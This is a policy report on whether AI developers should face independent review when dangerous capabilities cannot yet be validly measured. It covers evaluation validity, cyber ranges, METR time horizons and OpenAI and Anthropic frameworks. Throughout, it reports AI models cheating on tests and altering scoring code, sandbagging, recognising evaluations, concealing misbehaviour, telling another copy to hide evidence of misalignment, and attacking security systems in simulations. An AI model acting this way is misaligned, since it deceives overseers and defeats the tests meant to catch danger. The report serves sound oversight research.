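# When a risk cannot yet be measured: should AI developers have to submit to independent review?

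## What does it mean that a risk cannot yet be measured, and who can check it?

Companies that develop the most capable AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Structured tests of this kind are called evaluations. In most cases the company runs the evaluations, interprets the results and decides alone whether the model meets its safety requirements, which is known as self-certification. The alternative is independent review, in which people who are not controlled by the company and have no stake in the result examine the model or the company's evidence about it.

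If no accepted test exists for one of the risks, a developer must rely on judgement when deciding whether to release an AI system. Outsiders have no agreed standard for checking that judgement either.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, faced such a decision in February 2026. Its safety policy set a capability threshold, requiring stronger safeguards for any model able to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Claude Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of the tests for the company to easily rule out that ability. According to Anthropic's system card, the document that describes a model's testing, the company therefore relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could do the whole job with the supporting software then available or expected soon, though some thought it could with sufficiently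 powerful software. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold and released it.

### What makes a test valid

Measurement theorists use the term construct validity for whether an instrument measures what it is meant to measure. The concept has had little attention in AI evaluation, according to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026). The European Union has a more detailed standard. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act when their models carry systemic risks, roughly the risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The code is voluntary and dates from July 2025, and its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The signatories commit to evaluations of these risks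 that have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

An evaluation has internal validity when its results are as accurate as science allows within the test setting and its method has no flaws. Cheating can undermine this validity, because a model that passes by cheating has not shown the skill the task was designed to test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five leading models on cyber tasks and found that all five cheated. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares published evaluation reports with hundreds of logs from AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little human help. Some agents had found the answers in online blogs or altered the scoring code. Scores can also be too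 low. A scoring bug had led testers to underestimate one model by 16%, and some tests counted a refusal to answer as a failure.

A test has external validity if its result is a usable proxy for what the model does outside the test. SWE-Bench, a widely used programming test, falls short of this. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that the software projects' maintainers would not have accepted half of the solutions that passed. With dangerous behaviour, the worry is that a model acts differently once it detects a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites the system card of Claude Opus 4.7, which reported a 9% rate of output stating that the model appeared to be under evaluation. Good conduct in those cases is weak evidence about conduct in ordinary use.

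Reproducibility means that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results, so that other researchers can check them. If a developer publishes a score without the exact layout of its questions, a second team might label the answer options (1) and (2) instead of (A) and (B) and get a different score. In 2024, Apollo Research's *We need a Science of Evals* cited a report by Anthropic that such a change can shift accuracy by about five percentage points, and another group's finding of gaps of up to 76 points in some open models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists this sensitivity as an unsolved problem, made worse by limited public reporting.

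A test is valid only for a particular claim. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a hacking test that stops the agent when its computing budget runs out. The score correctly measures what the agent can do on that budget, but not how well it can hack in general. Even if the tester only wants to know the former, it remains uncertain whether real attackers would face the same limit.

A test can also have all three properties and still reveal little about a risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that most evaluations measure what a model can do, not directly how much danger it poses. Someone has to work out how the two are related. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic acknowledged in the Opus 4.6 system card that it had only a limited understanding of the likely attackers, the abilities that would matter to them and how those abilities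 translate into real-world risk. This was partly because access to information was restricted.

An evaluation is a validated method when evidence shows that it measures the intended risk, with known error and repeatable results. If no validated method exists for a risk, its measurement is immature. "Immature" describes how well the risk can be measured, not how serious it is, so a risk that nobody can measure may turn out to be small.

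Researchers have long called for work to close the gap. In 2024, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, compared model evaluation with the history of aviation and placed it at the nascent end. A nascent field, like flying in the early 1900s, has few agreed practices. A maturing field has informal norms. A mature field, as aviation became after about 1960, has formal standards and statistical estimates of confidence. Its practitioners can state what a test measures, how much of the range of possible inputs it covers and how often it will be wrong.

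*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) calls for theories that yield testable hypotheses, instruments whose results are consistent and generalise, and repeated refinement of both. It uses the thermometer as an example. Early thermometers gave different readings, and scientists learned what temperature was by working to calibrate them. For AI, the paper recommends comparing test results from before release with what happens afterwards, and correcting the tests to match. A developer therefore cannot produce a validated test in the weeks before a launch, because some of the evidence comes only when people use the model. If the risk is a catastrophe, nobody wants to get that evidence, because it would mean the catastrophe had happened.

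### Why a low score may show only a weak test

Testers see only as much of a model's ability as they manage to bring out, a process called elicitation. They can write better prompts, allow more computing time, train the model further or improve its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. On one automated evaluation, Anthropic got more than twice its standard result from Opus 4.6 by using an experimental scaffold. Anthropic also ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on a test of command-line work and recorded 57.5% with one scaffold and 64.7% with OpenAI's own.

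A high score is therefore stronger evidence than a low one. A high score, if legitimate, shows that the model has the ability. A low score alone does not show whether the model lacks the ability, the testers failed to find it, or the model held back, which evaluators call sandbagging. Kirgis and colleagues quote a reasoning trace in which OpenAI's o3 proposes giving wrong answers to physics questions because performing too well would bring a penalty. Apollo Research observed that each new prompting technique had raised scores on existing models, so any negative result might be overturned by the next technique.

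The resulting error is that the developer judges a dangerous model acceptable. Under the EU code, signatories have to match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model, and Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Signatories also have to apply a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation, but nobody has a principled way to set that margin when the test's error is unknown.

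### Who checks, and what they deliver

The developer has the fullest access to the model and the most to gain from a favourable answer. Outside assessors are typically small non-profits that work under contracts they negotiate with the developer. For example, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offered to pay every assessor, never made payment depend on the findings, and reviewed and approved what assessors published.

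Whether that counts as independence depends on the definition, so a developer can hire an outsider without obtaining independent review. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, also rules out payment tied to findings, but it calls for the evaluator to have full editorial control, which is hard to reconcile with a company's right of approval. The EU code (Samwald and colleagues) is stricter about money, defining an independent external party as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer.

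State bodies do not rely on developers' fees, but most of them cannot compel developers to cooperate. A discussion published by Lawfare counted ten government-backed AI institutes and similar offices worldwide, of which only the EU's AI Office is a regulator. The rest do scientific work for their governments. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that safety testing by outsiders depends on the companies' voluntary cooperation.

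What a checker delivers matters as much as who the checker is. A checker can deliver a test result. Before GPT-5's release, for example, outside groups measured how long a task the model could complete on its own and how well it handled virology problems. But where measurement is immature, an outside group's result has the same weakness as the developer's.

A review can also produce a critique of the developer's reasoning. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through the automation of research. METR judged that the staff survey behind the argument provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence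 alone, but accepted it on other grounds, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. The critique showed that the argument was weak without needing a validated test, but it could not supply the missing measurement of the risk.

OpenAI recommends this form of review when outside evaluations "may not yet exist". To estimate the worst case for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI trained it to be as dangerous as possible. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat the experiment, so assessors examined the method instead, and OpenAI changed the procedure in response. A reviewer can go further and build a separate case, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* did in a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

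A certificate goes further than either, because the reviewer vouches that the product or the company meets a standard. Certificates for ordinary information security are routine, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that assessment of AI-specific security risks is far less developed. It is an open question whether a reviewer could honestly certify a model against a risk that has no validated method of assessment. The paper proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. At the lowest level, which it equates with the best current practice, auditors still depend heavily on information from the company. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

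### Five responses to immature measurement

A developer or a lawmaker who faces a risk without a validated method can respond in five ways.

- Let the developer decide. Anthropic did this with its threshold for weapons of mass destruction when it released Opus 4.6, while admitting to substantial uncertainty.
- Require independent review. The EU code obliges signatories to use outside evaluators, with exceptions.
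- Assume the worst and add safeguards, as though the model had the dangerous ability. Anthropic took a step in this direction when it promised a report on sabotage risks, written to the standard of the higher threshold, for every model more capable than Opus 4.5. It no longer had to settle whether each model had crossed the line.
- Delay the product, or delay the rule until a standard exists.
- Leave the risk out of scope. Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for cyber risk at the time of Opus 4.6, although the model had exhausted the company's cyber tests. The company promised harder tests and closer monitoring.

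A developer can use several of these responses at once for different risks, as the examples from a single release show. The responses differ in who bears the consequences of not knowing how large a risk is. If the developer is wrong, self-certification and exclusion leave the public to bear the harm. Delay and extra safeguards burden the developer and its customers, and may protect against a danger that does not exist. Independent review gives the judgement to someone else, who, at least at first, cannot measure the risk either. The sections that follow use these five responses to compare company policies, laws and the rules of other industries.

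Rules for independent review also need an escalation trigger, a condition that, once met, moves a decision from self-certification to independent review. A trigger is automatic if nobody may waive it. External review of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report was discretionary. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in its governance, could request one, but Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it had not done so.

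Many different conditions could trigger a review. Brundage and colleagues observe that regulators often use computing power, revenue or spending, which are easy to administer but are only proxies for what a model can do. The computing power used in initial training became a poorer guide as developers relied more on later stages of training and on computing at the time of use. Capability thresholds are more closely related to the danger, but applying them requires measuring the capability, which nobody can do reliably while the methods are immature. If a weak test produces a low score, a model can cross the threshold without triggering a review.

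Under the proposal, a decision about a severe risk would go to independent review if no validated method existed for measuring that risk, whatever the developer's own tests showed. Neither the developer nor a regulator could waive the review. The rule would also need a condition for returning the decision to the developer, and someone other than the developer would have to judge when a method was good enough to meet it.

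## Which AI risks can today's tests measure?

Testing reliably whether a model is safe before its release has become harder, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries, guided this survey of the evidence. Models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and they exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected until after release. Models' abilities are also uneven, which makes a score on one task a poor guide to performance on another. A leading system may answer expert-level science questions but fail to recover from a basic error in a longer piece of work.

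Tests of hacking come closest to a validated method, because testers can see whether a break-in succeeded. Tests of automated AI research have a clear unit of measurement, but in 2026 the models became too capable for these tests to measure. For biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and loss of control, estimating real harm from test results still depends largely on judgement.

### Cyberattack

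The most direct method is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model attacks without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network built by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

By December, two OpenAI models had beaten a harder range called Zero Energy (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak route left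 by its builders for the model to find, so a model had to discover a way in that nobody had planned.

GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all 11 runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

These results are strong evidence because they rest on an observable outcome, so nobody had to interpret a survey or decide how much credit a partly correct answer deserved. If the runs were independent, 12 successes out of 12 imply with 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate in this setting is above about 78%.

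"In this setting" is an important restriction. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the limits that the institute acknowledged. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what the public can do with the released product. The network had automated security controls but no security team watching it, so the test could not show whether a model would avoid detection or keep its access. The network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The institute plans to test break-ins from outside the network separately.

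As with other low scores, a failure on a range is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability. The institute noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have got in with more time, different prompts or more tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an earlier range evaluation by the institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. The institute describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", even for the models that succeeded.

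It is less clear how well a range predicts attacks on real systems. Irregular, a security company, tests models on real software and hardware. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard, but none in the top category, "Elite". GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that the labels do not match what is difficult for a model. Outside testing, OpenAI models have broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although OpenAI states that Astra was not involved. This shows that some hacking ability carries over to real targets, but not how much a given range score should worry a defender.

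### Automated AI research

The concern is that AI systems could take over the work of building their successors, and that development would then move faster than people can supervise it. The best-known measure is METR's 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed half the time. An agent with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a job that would take an expert ten hours, however long the agent itself takes.

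To estimate the horizon, METR times people on more than a hundred software tasks and has the model attempt the same tasks, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the logarithm of the human time, t:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·ln t))

Here a reflects the model's general ability, and b reflects how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length t at which p equals one half, or e^(a/b). This point can be estimated well only if the data include tasks that the model usually solves and longer tasks that it usually fails. If the model solves nearly every task, the curve crosses one half beyond the longest tasks tested, so the estimate is an extrapolation.

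In June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in this way and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests used to score it. The result varied by a factor of more than twenty depending on how METR treated such runs.

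| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, since a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to do the work. Counting it as success credits the model with skill it never showed, and produces a figure far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and the resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time human work.

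Cheating had distorted earlier estimates too. OpenAI's playbook reports that METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, but fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers disqualified successes that came from exploiting the scoring. The deeper problem is a shortage of hard tasks. Most tasks in METR's original set took people eight hours or less, and METR's February progress report (2026) described even the expanded set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models already solve most of it. For Claude Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and a METR researcher quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI called the measurement "extremely noisy". Small choices in the analysis also matter more now. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model in March, the estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%, while those for earlier models changed less.

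METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. Both suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. This is reasonable evidence when progress is steady, but a trend is least useful for detecting a sudden jump, which is when a safety threshold matters most.

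METR chose its tasks to capture skills that research and software engineering require. Even if the time horizon were measured precisely, someone would still have to argue that success on individual tasks indicates an ability to run a whole research programme.

### Biological and chemical weapons

For these weapons, developers most want to know whether a model could meaningfully help a novice make one. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies found in 2025 that testing before release could not rule this out, and they released their models with additional safeguards. The companies could act without proof that the models were dangerous, but their tests could neither confirm the risk nor dismiss it.

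Testers can get a usable measure of a model's knowledge by asking it difficult questions, as outside groups did with virology before the release of GPT-5, and comparing its answers with what specialists know to be correct. The AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 leading systems across chemistry, biology and cybersecurity.

Test results are a weaker guide to real-world harm for biological weapons than for cyberattacks. A simulated network is built like a real one, and breaking into it takes much the same work. A written answer about a virus is further removed from a weapon. A novice would still have to obtain materials, handle them and notice when something had gone wrong, and no responsible tester can let volunteers make the weapon to see whether they succeed. Researchers can study harmless substitutes or single stages of the process, but they then have to estimate how success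 at those stages would combine. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, it admitted that it had a limited understanding of how to get from test results to real-world risk.

### Harmful manipulation

Researchers can measure persuasion in experiments that compare the effects of AI-written and human-written material. Bengio and colleagues report that in such experiments AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content. The human-written material provides a meaningful baseline, and other researchers can repeat the experiment.

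The experiment measures how people react in a study. Manipulation on a large scale also depends on whether the material reaches people, whether they trust its source and whether the effect lasts. Field data could help connect experimental results to large-scale manipulation, but such data are scarce even for better-documented harms. People have used AI systems for scams, fraud and blackmail, yet Bengio and colleagues found only limited systematic data on how common or severe those harms are. Without field data, researchers cannot check whether the models that persuade best in an experiment also do the most damage outside it.

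### Loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot stop them. Testers have to find out what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. They often put the model in a simulation where it could misbehave and count how often it does. In September 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models.

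Evaluators can also look at incidents from a developer's own use of a model. METR did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, although its testing focused on capability, which it considers the more important limit on catastrophic risk from current models. From its own observations and incidents OpenAI shared, METR concluded that the model had some openly undesirable tendencies, including cheating and concealing misbehaviour.

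METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the misbehaviour, because it would probably also catch more serious tendencies such as systematic power-seeking. But METR might become more concerned if a later model showed far fewer bad tendencies, because the model could have learned to evade detection. Some of the reported incidents already involved attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR considers it impossible to determine through ordinary testing before release whether a model with a clean record is safe or hides its conduct well, because this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

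### How well models recognise tests

Whether a clean test result can be trusted depends partly on whether the model detects that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic recent measurement of this. It gave 12 models 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. It asked them up to five questions about each record, such as whether the exchange served a real need or had been constructed to observe the model.

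Each model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1.0. The scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model scored highest at each of the three companies with closed models in the study (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI).

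Li and colleagues also found that this ability is hard to measure. Questions that worked well on one model could perform near chance on another. About 11% of the variation in the answers depended on which model had produced the real-use records, when ideally none would have.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested unless prompted. Reading the model's reasoning is one way to check. OpenAI's playbook describes a test by Apollo Research in which GPT-5.5 understood that high scores might lead developers to remove its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered 99.6% to 100% of questions correctly. But its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test in 52% of samples, compared with 0% in the comparison condition. The high scores might mean that GPT-5.5 does not deliberately underperform, or that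 it answered correctly because it recognised the test.

Reading a model's reasoning can also miss when it recognises a test without saying so. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found extremely low rates of models saying they were being tested, but treats these rates only as a lower bound on awareness. Measuring what happens inside the model can detect more. *The Evaluation Differential* cites measurements of internal activity consistent with recognising a test in about 26% of problems in one programming benchmark and 16% in a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations with Claude.

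There is less agreement on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, examined hazardous tasks in which the model's reasoning was visible. The model appeared to suspect a test in 19% of the episodes that called for a single response, and in 6% of those in which it acted step by step and saw the consequences. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it appeared to suspect a test, compared with 39% of the others. The two other open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, also behaved unsafely less often when they appeared to suspect a test.

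This is a correlation, and the scenarios that look most like tests may also be the most obviously dangerous. *SayDo* did not find that awareness of being tested systematically influenced outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that the correct behaviour might be to refuse. It then carried out the hazardous instruction because it guessed that the evaluation required it to complete the task.

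Experiments that alter a model's internal activity give more direct evidence of cause and effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which raising or lowering models' awareness of being tested changed their safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested.

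The evidence that leading models can recognise tests is much stronger than the evidence about how this affects their behaviour. This uncertainty is a problem for safety decisions because testers cannot apply a standard correction to their scores if awareness makes one model behave better, another worse and a third no differently. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports at least one case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

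### How often a trigger would fire

At the end of 2026, none of the five risks has a validated test. A rule that automatically required independent review when a risk had no such test would cover all five, and therefore nearly every new frontier model. OpenAI alone released GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra between July and November. Under that rule, each would have been reviewed for cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, automated research and loss of control, and also for manipulation if the rule counted it as a severe risk.

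Cyberattack is the most borderline case. A less strict rule might require only that a particular result settle the question, not that the method be valid in general. Under that rule, GPT-6.2 Astra would not need a review of its hacking ability, because the AI Security Institute's results support OpenAI's decision to give the model its highest cyber rating. The remaining uncertainty would concern its safeguards, which also need testing. When the institute tested the safeguards on GPT-5.5, its experts found a single attack method that got past them on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided.

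GPT-5.6 Sol would still go to review under the less strict rule, because its failures on Zero Energy do not show that it lacks the ability. A rule like this would require review mainly when test results look reassuring, and developers would find it hardest to avoid review for the models they believed to be safest.

A measurable risk can also become harder to measure as models improve. METR's time horizon estimates were more precise when models still failed many of its tasks. The AI Security Institute spent five months building the Zero Energy range and expected it to remain difficult for some time, but the Astra models solved it the first time the institute used it. The range can now show that a future model is at least as capable as the Astra models at this kind of attack, but not how much more capable it is.

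## What do AI developers' own policies do when a risk cannot be measured?

Several leading developers have published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which work only if tests can show whether a model has crossed them.

Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's own rules, a company that cannot measure a risk may do more research, add safeguards or explain its reasoning at length. Neither company has to bring in an independent reviewer merely because it lacks a valid test.

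### OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves its strictest procedures for three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each category has two thresholds. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches the High threshold, and must also have them during development if the model reaches the Critical threshold.

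OpenAI tracks a risk in this way only if it meets five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a way in which frontier AI would lead to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
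- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to repair it.

A capability that fails one of these criteria but could still contribute to severe harm can become a Research Category. OpenAI promises to study how such harm might happen, work on better evaluations, and publish summaries where feasible. It also lists a potential response for each of the five current categories.

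| Research Category | The concern | Potential response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | The model carries out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category |
| Sandbagging | The model performs differently in safety tests than in real conditions | Find an elicitation method that overcomes the problem, or assume a conservative upper bound on the model's ability |
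| Autonomous replication and adaptation | The model survives, copies itself, resists shutdown and acquires resources | Turn this into a Tracked Category |
| Undermining safeguards | The model deceives its overseers or sabotages protections | Require safeguards that hold up against this behaviour if the model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | The model helps someone create a nuclear or radiological threat | Heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government |

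Two of these responses take effect only when the model reaches a threshold for another risk that OpenAI can measure. The response to sandbagging deals with poor measurement more directly, because OpenAI would assume that the model is more capable than its score suggests. OpenAI would still have to use judgement to choose the upper bound, as developers do when they set a safety margin under the EU code. Secrecy is the obstacle to measuring the risk from nuclear weapons. OpenAI explains that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting.

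OpenAI's first framework also covered persuasion, but the second dropped it because it did not meet the criteria. OpenAI argued that many of the dangers of persuasion call for a society-wide response. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objected that society could not cope with a model at the old Critical level of persuasion and that a company has to track risks "long before they become problems".

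The measurability criterion makes the strictness of the policy depend on the state of the science as well as on the danger. A risk as severe as a cyberattack could receive less scrutiny because researchers understand it less well. There is still a case for the criterion, since a threshold that nobody can test for may give false assurance.

OpenAI tracks only measurable risks, which also affects who examines a model. It will work with third parties to evaluate a model's capabilities if it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing in a Tracked Category, and then only "when available and feasible". Outside testing of safeguards depends on similar conditions. The promise of outside capability testing therefore covers the risks with better tests and leaves out the Research Categories. A review requirement triggered by immature measurement would instead cover the risks with weaker tests.

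OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, may also ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence. It then recommends what to do, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. A board committee oversees these decisions.

New laws brought some of the missing risks back into OpenAI's published policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company complies with California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. It covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, and it sets a lower bar for severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI (2026) says the older *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

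However, OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets no risk levels for it, preferring to monitor how people use a model after release. It sets three tiers for loss of control, which are also exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. A model in the highest tier is so good at concealment that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control. The better a model is at concealment, the less evidence its developer will have that it belongs in this tier. For all these risks, OpenAI writes that it "may" seek input from outside experts.

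### How OpenAI handled a threshold it could not rule out

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also reports that the company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. The company faced this situation in August 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on preliminary tests and expert assessments, OpenAI could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability.

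OpenAI tightened its security controls, paused internal work on Astra that did not meet them and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent. It also promised to work with government agencies and "select AI safety organizations" on testing. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in part of the company's training after other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold. The new monitoring used additional computing power equal to roughly 20% of the computing power it monitored.

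On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. Experts had watched the model find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combine them into a working attack. In this case, OpenAI was right to act before it was certain. If it had waited for proof, it would have had over three weeks less to secure the model.

Because of the doubt, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and judged for itself whether they were good enough. The *Preparedness Framework* calls for halting further development at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In practice, OpenAI continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, restarted the large run on 28 August and announced four days later that the safeguards reduced the risk enough for release.

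OpenAI supported that conclusion with test results. Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to get round its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In other tests, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of these tests and Astra in none.

These are large improvements, but they do not settle how much protection is enough. About one in twelve of the requests still got past the model's own refusals, and OpenAI relied on further layers of protection to catch them. When the second version of the framework came out, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another forum commentary, had criticised it for not stating how confident OpenAI has to be that its safeguards work. The commentary found the new structure more sensible than the old one, but it argued that the framework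 "isn't much of a commitment" without a required level of confidence.

OpenAI has since proposed a more demanding standard for its own training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI described safety cases as an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

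### Anthropic's earlier rule of adding safeguards when in doubt

Between October 2024 and February 2026, Anthropic's policy required the company to show that a new model was sufficiently far below each capability threshold for stronger safeguards. If the company could not show this, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic applied this rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out as it had for earlier models. It therefore released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against misuse and theft of the model.

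Anthropic made the precaution permanent in the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in which it promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections for models with this ability. These protections include automated filters on what users ask and what the model answers, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security controls.

This rule let Anthropic act even though it could not settle the question by testing. The rule did not require independent review of the decision, and it was practical only where the company had suitable safeguards that it was willing to adopt. Anthropic had such safeguards for biological weapons because it had been planning the ASL-3 protections since at least 2024.

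Automated AI research was a harder case. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy page that it was increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that a model had reached this threshold, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still determined, based largely on impressions and a staff survey, that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold. As a partial precaution, it published the promised report on sabotage risks, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

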